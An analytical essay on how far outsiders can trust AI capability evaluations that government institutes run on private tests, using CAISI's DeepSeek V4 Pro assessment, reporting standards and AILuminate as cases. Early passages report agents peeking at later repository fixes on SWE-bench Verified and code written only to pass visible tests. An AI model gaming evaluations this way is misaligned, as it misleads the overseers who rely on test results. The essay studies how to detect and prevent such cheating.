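Other evidence from the same period supports openness better than the cheating rates do. Users of SWE-bench Verified discovered that agents could sometimes look through a project's history and see how programmers had later fixed the bug. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recounts that logs of earlier submissions were public, so outsiders could assess how much the loophole had affected the leaderboard. CAISI then searched its own logs and found that Claude Opus 4 had looked at later changes in some cases, but never at the official solution to the bug it was fixing.

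CAISI also learned from published transcripts that other testers ran SWE-bench Verified without internet access, while it had been running the test with access. It has since decided to run coding tests offline, and to let agents in cyber tests install software but visit only approved websites. Testers can already set such limits with Inspect's public sandboxing software.

Outsiders have also reported faults that make models look less capable. Bulanek (2026), in *The CVE-Bench Grader Gap*, found that CVE-Bench's grader sometimes returned a server error without evaluating the attack, and the harness recorded this as a failed attack. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, an error like this could make a risky model look safe. Bulanek runs a security company that was testing its own agent, so the company had an interest in a higher score, but the benchmark is public and anyone can check the claim.

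CVE-Bench's developers found one of its two larger problems in their own trial runs and fixed the other with the help of a checklist for agent tests, so neither is a clear example of outside review. Publication still helped, because CAISI could plan to adopt the fixes for its non-public version without working them out again. A government body that wrote all its own software would lose this benefit.

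Most of the faults in these examples were in the tasks, their graders or the settings for a particular benchmark, not in a general framework like Inspect. If the tasks had been private, publishing Inspect wouldn't have revealed those faults. Publishing it lets outsiders check the shared parts, such as the sandbox, the logging and the standard scorers, but the institute still has to find the faults in its private tasks.

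AISI's earlier transcript study shows that an institute can find some of these faults without outside help. AISI reviewed 6,390 transcripts from its private cyber tasks and found that one model had not engaged with the task in at least 30% of its attempts, typically using the submit tool to send refusals instead of flags. From the pass rate alone, this looked like a lack of ability.

An institute can keep part of the scoring secret while using a public harness. CAISI suggests adding checks that the agent doesn't know about, such as extra tests of a program with different values, which would catch code written only to pass the visible tests. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, these checks are part of the key, so the institute should be able to replace them if they leak. It could also keep prompts and tool names secret and change them for each round of tests. But new wording can change a model's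 score, as Biderman and colleagues found with multiple-choice questions, so the institute would need to run some models with both the old and new versions before comparing results across rounds.

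## Whether outsiders can trust a score from a test they cannot see

In October 2026 the data company Scale AI announced DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions built with CAISI, which had recently changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale tested about 30 leading models on the questions. The models were right about half the time, and the best scored about 67%. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said that keeping the questions away from models makes it possible to "trust the results".

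Keeping the questions secret makes it more likely that the models had never seen them. But a score of 67% supports a conclusion about chemical weapons only if the questions are also relevant to the danger and are numerous and varied enough to represent the subject, the reference answers are correct, and the grading is fair. Secrecy improves none of these, and it prevents outsiders from checking them.

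Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, gave protein synthesis as an example of a topic, because the same process can produce useful or harmful material. The example gives readers a rough idea of what the test is about, but they can't judge the test's relevance without knowing whether a high-scoring model would help a poisoner past a step he could not manage alone.

Wrong reference answers usually make models look weaker than they are. If a share f of the answers in the key are wrong, and a model with true accuracy a never makes the same mistakes as the key, its expected score is a(1 − f). With 10% of the key wrong, a model with a true accuracy of 70% scores 63%. If the tester's danger threshold were 65%, the faulty key alone would move the model from above the threshold to below it.

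With 600 questions, a score of 67% has a small standard error, about 1.9 percentage points. But this calculation assumes that the questions are a random sample of the subject, and in DualChem experts selected them. If they had included too many questions about making chemicals and too few about storing them, the standard error would not reflect that imbalance.

An open harness lets outsiders check the testing procedure. When CAISI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, it used an agent that comes with Inspect and published the token limits. Anyone with enough computing power can download the same agent and model, run them on the public bug-fixing test SWE-bench Verified, and see whether they also score about 74%. A match would suggest that CAISI had set up the model properly, but it would give no information about the tasks in PortBench, a private test that CAISI ran with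 the same software.

Governments sometimes withhold the procedure too, which is less open than running a private test on public software. In August 2026 the White House said it had finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but it did not disclose the document, the metrics or the date when companies would start using it (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026). The non-profit Protect Democracy requested the records and sued for them, and the government released 132 pages. The AI critic Gary Marcus wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that these pages revealed the framework only "very partly".

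### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI (2026) concluded that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of about two months. CAISI used nine benchmarks in five subjects and described two of them as "held-out and uncontaminated". One was the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2, a newer version of the ARC-AGI puzzles. The other was PortBench, which CAISI built to test whether a model can produce a working version of a command-line program in a different programming language.

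| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | 71% | 32% | 46% | 32% (estimated) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software | 81% | 73% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (held out) | Software | 78% | 41% | 60% | 44% |
| FrontierScience | Science | 79% | 74% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 96% | 87% | 91% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (held out) | Abstract reasoning | 79% | No result | 63% | 46% |
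| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 90% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 93% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 92% | 94% | 96% |

To turn these scores into months, CAISI used a simple form of item response theory. It gave each model i an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and assumed that the model solves the task with probability

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty therefore has an even chance of solving it. CAISI found the abilities and difficulties that best fitted the results, giving equal weight to each of the five subjects. It then put the abilities on a scale where 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of success. V4 scored 800 and Opus 4.6 scored 999, so on a task that V4 has an even chance of solving, Opus 4.6 would have a chance of about 75%. V4's ability was close to that of GPT-5,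 which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

CAISI doesn't count CTF-Archive-Diamond as held out, although it mentions the benchmark alongside two private tests, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, when it lists those on which V4 did poorly. The centre built CTF-Archive-Diamond from 285 capture-the-flag tasks on a cybersecurity platform developed by Arizona State University. Although CAISI chose the tasks itself, people outside the government had access to them, so solutions could have reached any model's training data.

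The main objection to the eight-month figure is that outsiders can't verify the private results behind it. In May, CAISI described PortBench in one sentence and promised a fuller account later. It did not give the number of tasks, an example or a human score. The ARC Prize Foundation, which owns the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, can check CAISI's result on them, though CAISI averaged the scores differently from the foundation's official method. CAISI also called the puzzles uncontaminated but acknowledged that a few third parties might have seen them.

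CAISI says it chose its benchmarks in advance instead of picking them by their results. This would rule out the easiest way to make a rival look bad, but readers have to take CAISI's word for it. A dated public list would have let them check, and for private tests CAISI could have published a hash of the list.

The US government also had an interest in the result. When it released CAISI's earlier tests of DeepSeek models, in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025), the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that "American AI dominates". Those tests also included private benchmarks, which CAISI had built with universities and other federal agencies. But in the 2026 evaluation, CAISI called DeepSeek's V4 the most capable Chinese model it had tested, and found it cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI would probably have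 left out these findings if it had been determined to embarrass DeepSeek.

### Why the two estimates differ

DeepSeek's results put V4 about level with Opus 4.6, so comparing the two models shows how much CAISI's conclusion depends on tests that outsiders can't rerun. The averages below give each subject equal weight, as CAISI did, but don't adjust for the difficulty of individual tasks.

| Benchmarks included | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro | Gap |
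|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 71% | 63% | 8 points |
| Without PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 | 75% | 71% | 4 points |
| Without CTF-Archive-Diamond either | 85% | 84% | 1 point |

About half of the gap comes from the two held-out tests. Most of the rest comes from CTF-Archive-Diamond, where CAISI ran V4 on only some of the tasks and estimated the full score. On the other six benchmarks, the two models score almost the same, as DeepSeek's results suggested.

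V4 probably did worse on PortBench than on public tests because PortBench is harder and separates strong models from weaker ones better, though DeepSeek may also have trained V4 on the public tests, deliberately or not. SWE-bench Verified and PortBench both test software engineering, and V4 scored 30 points lower on PortBench. GPT-5.4 mini scored 32 points lower, Opus 4.6 scored 19 points lower and GPT-5.5 only 3. Contamination would be the better explanation only if GPT-5.4 mini was as contaminated as V4. V4 also did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which it could have seen in training. Contamination may still have helped V4 in mathematics, where it scored 3 to 7 points higher than GPT-5.4 mini, but the scores there are too close to 100% to be strong evidence.

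PortBench is unlikely to have leaked to DeepSeek during the evaluation, because CAISI ran the downloaded model on cloud processors instead of using DeepSeek's service. If any tasks leaked from the servers running closed American models, they would have helped those models.

V4's uneven skills explain the results better. It is good at hard science and mathematics questions, and weaker at unfamiliar puzzles and long technical tasks that require tools. DeepSeek chose the benchmarks for its report and CAISI chose a different set, so both sets of scores can be accurate. CAISI's method estimates a single overall ability for each model, which hides this unevenness. If CAISI had given more weight to mathematics and science, the lag would have been shorter. The method also treats every answer as right or wrong, whereas PortBench awards scores on a continuous scale. CAISI left PortBench out of its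 cost comparison for that reason, but did not explain how it included the scores in its ability estimate.

Outsiders are least able to rule out faults in PortBench. A fault that made a few tasks impossible would lower every score without changing the models' ranking much. A fault would distort the lag only if it hurt V4 more than its rivals, for example because the token limit or the agent software suited the American models better. CAISI checked its set-up by reproducing DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, but that is a question-and-answer test, so the check could not reveal a problem with the agent. CAISI also acknowledges that it tends to get lower scores on SWE-bench Verified than other testers do, probably because of its prompts, agent software and token limits. It had already found loopholes in its own version of CVE-Bench, so PortBench could have faults too.

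British tests offer a partial check. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that V4 Pro and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. That lag is longer than DeepSeek's results implied and shorter than CAISI's estimate of eight months. The British tests cover only cyber, so they can't confirm the PortBench scores. Still, two governments found V4 more than two months behind. The lag on long technical tasks is probably real, but CAISI's eight-month figure depends heavily on which tests it included and how it weighted them. The evidence that contamination caused the difference is weak.

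### Saying more about a private test

CAISI could have answered several of these objections without releasing any tasks. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, calls for the number of questions, an example with an answer, the grading method, the exact version of the model, the margin of error and a comparison with human performance. Its developers consulted 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society, and expect it to extend fairly easily to subjects such as cybersecurity. By this standard, CAISI's account of PortBench described the model and the agent well but lacked the number of tasks, an example, a margin of error for the score and a human comparison. CAISI's later 21-page assessment of GLM-5.2 gave more detail, including standard errors for its benchmark scores and an appendix describing the benchmarks.

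Companies have left similar gaps. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to the reports that accompanied OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For 16 of the standard's 23 criteria, at least one report gave some of the information, but the documentation for any single test usually met far fewer. Of the 19 criteria that applied to individual tests, Gemini's report met at most 5 for any test, even in part, while the other two reports met 11 for their best-documented tests. None of the reports included an example question, a full description of how the company had drawn out the model's abilities, or the results that would have changed its conclusion about the risk.

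These reports were among the most detailed of their time, so others were probably worse, but the companies wrote them before STREAM existed. Reed and colleagues had also helped develop the standard they were applying, and they accept that other people might have graded some items differently. They sent their assessments to the companies for comment before publishing.

One test in the Opus 4 report shows how little a score can mean without such details. It was a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons, which Anthropic said covered "specific steps of the weaponization pathway". Readers could not tell whether the questions required a model to recall facts or to plan, or whether a general summary would count as a good answer. The set is also so small that a score of 50% has a standard error of nearly 9 points. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing one question with the pathogen's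 name removed. This would make the test much easier to understand, with little risk of contamination.

The format of the questions can also change the conclusion. OpenAI reported that o3 and its older model o1 had both scored 59% on a version of the Virology Capabilities Test in which the model picks one correct answer. The equal scores suggest no progress. SecureBio later ran its recommended version, in which the model has to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI had disclosed the format, but readers could not tell how much it mattered until SecureBio, which had the questions, ran the other version.

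Like Bowen and colleagues, STREAM asks companies to show an independent body any details that are too dangerous to publish, but it also asks for a statement from that body in the report. When a government institute runs its own tests, another country's institute could act as the independent body. STREAM assesses only the quality of the report, so a tester could meet every criterion and still have a poor test, though readers would have a better chance of noticing.

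The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, has a more cautious scheme for biology. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) sorts information by who should see it:

| Audience | Information |
|---|---|
| The public | Research question, general method, models tested, overall results, human scores, limitations, and one example question with hazardous details removed |
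| Trusted researchers, companies and government agencies | Full description of the threat, detailed methods and analysis, and general techniques for improving a model's performance |
| Only those who need it, such as the developer, the evaluator or national security officials | Private question sets, training data, and weaknesses that somebody could exploit in a particular model |

A test result can change which row a piece of information belongs in. For instance, if a test shows that a model is unusually helpful to attackers, the forum would withhold the model's name. It would allow wider discussion of a weakness after the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months.

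Some experts told the forum that testers should disclose more when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability than when they claim that it has one. This is a good rule for government institutes that run private tests, because outsiders need details to tell a real lack of ability from a refusal or a poor set-up. The details of a failed attempt are also usually less useful to an attacker than those of a successful one.

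Outside critics can check little under this scheme, because most of the people entitled to see a private question set are involved in the test or have an interest in its result. The forum acknowledges that evaluators might sometimes share their question sets through trusted networks, and independent checking would depend on that exception.

### Publishing a sample of a hidden test

MLCommons lets the public see part of its safety test, AILuminate. For version 1.0, it bought new prompts from three main suppliers and drew a practice set and an official set, each of 12,000 prompts, at random from the same pool, as Ghosh, Luger and colleagues explain in *AILUMINATE* (2025). Each set has 1,000 prompts in each of 12 hazard categories, such as violent crime or privacy. Developers can request the full practice set, and anyone can download a tenth of it. MLCommons keeps the official set secret and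 uses it to grade chatbots. It also has reserve prompts that it can rotate into the official set to check for signs that developers have tuned their models to the old ones.

Drawing both sets from one pool lets readers judge the quality of a test they can't see. Suppose critics read the 1,200 public prompts and find that 60, or 5%, are badly written. If MLCommons chose the public prompts at random, the rate in the hidden set is probably between about 4% and 6%. Readers can't make this estimate from examples the tester picked by hand, because testers naturally pick good ones. The two sets are also large enough to make it easy to detect a chatbot tuned to the practice prompts, since a gap of even about one percentage point between its rates of unsafe answers on the two sets would be unlikely to arise by chance.

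MLCommons hides the details of its grader as well as the official prompts. Its open software, ModelBench, sends out the prompts and collects the answers, but several language models working together decide which answers are unsafe. The organisation doesn't disclose which models they are, how it trained them or how it combines their verdicts. A developer who had this grader could use it to filter a chatbot's answers and get a perfect score without making the chatbot perfectly safe.

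This secrecy extends to the grader, whose mistakes are the largest source of error that Ghosh and colleagues report having observed. They designed the grader to let as few unsafe answers through as possible, so it flags many safe ones. The highest grade allows at most 0.1% of answers to be unsafe, or 12 out of 12,000. If the grader wrongly flagged 1% of safe answers, a chatbot that gave only safe answers would have about 120 marked unsafe and miss that grade. The lower grades are less sensitive to these mistakes because they compare a chatbot with reference models that the same grader has marked. A tester could reduce the doubt by publishing the grader's error rates on a sample that people have also marked.

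AISI could copy this design for harmless material, such as general laboratory questions or practice machines with planted weaknesses. It can't publish a random sample of questions about nerve agents, but it could let another institute draw the sample and report how many questions were relevant, correctly answered and fairly graded.

### A second tester

Britain's AISI and America's CAISI already test some models together. In July 2026 they examined the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) combines a public test, ExploitBench from Carnegie Mellon University, with AISI's own cyber range, The Last Ones. In ExploitBench, models try to exploit 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome.

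ExploitBench and the range ranked the models in the same order. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The best American models scored much higher and gained full control of the target in 20 of the 41 tasks on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none. In the range, the best American models reached step 28.5 of 32 on average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and GLM-5.2 reached step 11. Outsiders can rerun ExploitBench, so its results make those from the range more believable. DeepSeek V4 is a harder case because its results on the public science and mathematics tests did not match its PortBench results, and readers had to decide which to believe.

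The agreement does not prove that the range is sound. The institutes based Kimi K3's overall cyber score on ExploitBench alone, and warned that this score was less certain than those of other models. Only one of Kimi K3's ten attempts at the range succeeded completely. A joint report is also weaker evidence than two separate evaluations, because a mistake in a shared test affects both institutes' conclusions.

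A second institute can check a private test by inspecting and rerunning the original tasks, which would catch wrong answers and broken graders. Or it can write its own tasks from the same description without seeing the originals, which would show whether the conclusion depends on one group's choice of tasks. For PortBench, AISI could write a few dozen program-translation tasks and see whether V4 still trailed Opus 4.6 by about 16 points. Writing new tasks would take more work, but CAISI wouldn't have to share anything secret. Ideally, each institute would record its results before seeing the other's.

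Two allied governments may still share an interest, particularly when they assess a Chinese model, so a tester with different ties would add more. DeepSeek hired the safety organisation Concordia AI to assess V4 Pro 0813, a later version of the model. That assessment concerns safety, so it can't settle how far the original V4 lagged. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) states that Concordia AI designed and ran the tests and interpreted the results, that DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings, and that the fee did not depend on them. DeepSeek still chose and paid the assessor. Any tester could publish terms like these without revealing any test questions, and readers need them to judge how independent a second opinion is.

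### Human scores

Readers can interpret a score on a private test more easily if they know how people do on it. In its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind compared the model's biology and chemistry results only with those of earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications. The model beat the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The results, which had looked like steady progress between versions, also suggested that the model could match specialists. The virology comparison was uneven because the experts had taken a harder version of the test than the model had.

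Human scores can also expose faults in a private test. If qualified specialists with plenty of time get only 60%, the questions may be very hard or part of the answer key may be wrong, and the tester should find out which. Even an estimate of human effort gives readers some idea of what it means for a model to finish a test. AISI and CAISI, for example, say that an expert would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones.

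The people whose scores are compared with the model's have to see the questions, and any of them might leak what they saw. A tester can limit the damage by giving each person a random subset of the questions. The tester should also report who the people were, how they were recruited and how long they had, as STREAM recommends. Beating rushed students is much weaker evidence of a model's ability than beating well-paid specialists, and readers can't tell from the test's name which group the model was compared with.

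### What official guidance asks of testers

NIST took comments on AI 800-2, its draft guide to automated testing, until 31 March 2026. The guide is voluntary and covers how to choose benchmarks, run them and report the results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science based its own July guidance on it, still citing the initial draft. In November NIST asked for comments by 22 February on another draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which covers tests of how much AI improves what people can do.

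The international network lets testers decide whether to keep questions private, but several of its recommendations would make a score from a private test easier to trust. It advises testers to compare an automatic grader with human judgements on a representative sample, report uncertainty, and keep full logs of both the model's work and the grader's. Another institute could later use those logs to check a disputed result without rerunning the test.

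The network also warns testers not to adjust their prompts on the questions they use for the final score. It suggests setting aside a handful of questions for early trials, 70–80% for adjusting the set-up and 20–30% for the reported result, though it calls these percentages a rule of thumb and says the number of questions matters more. Splitting a small private test this way makes its score less precise. With 300 questions, using a quarter of them for the final score leaves 75 and raises the standard error of a 50% score from 2.9 percentage points to 5.8. To avoid this, a tester could adjust its prompts on similar public questions and save the private ones for the final run.

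The guidance is for testers who use existing automated tests. It does not cover how to build a new test or interpret the results, and it leaves most problems specific to agent tests to other documents. An institute that writes its own cyber range and keeps it private has to look elsewhere for advice on convincing outsiders that the range measures what it is supposed to.
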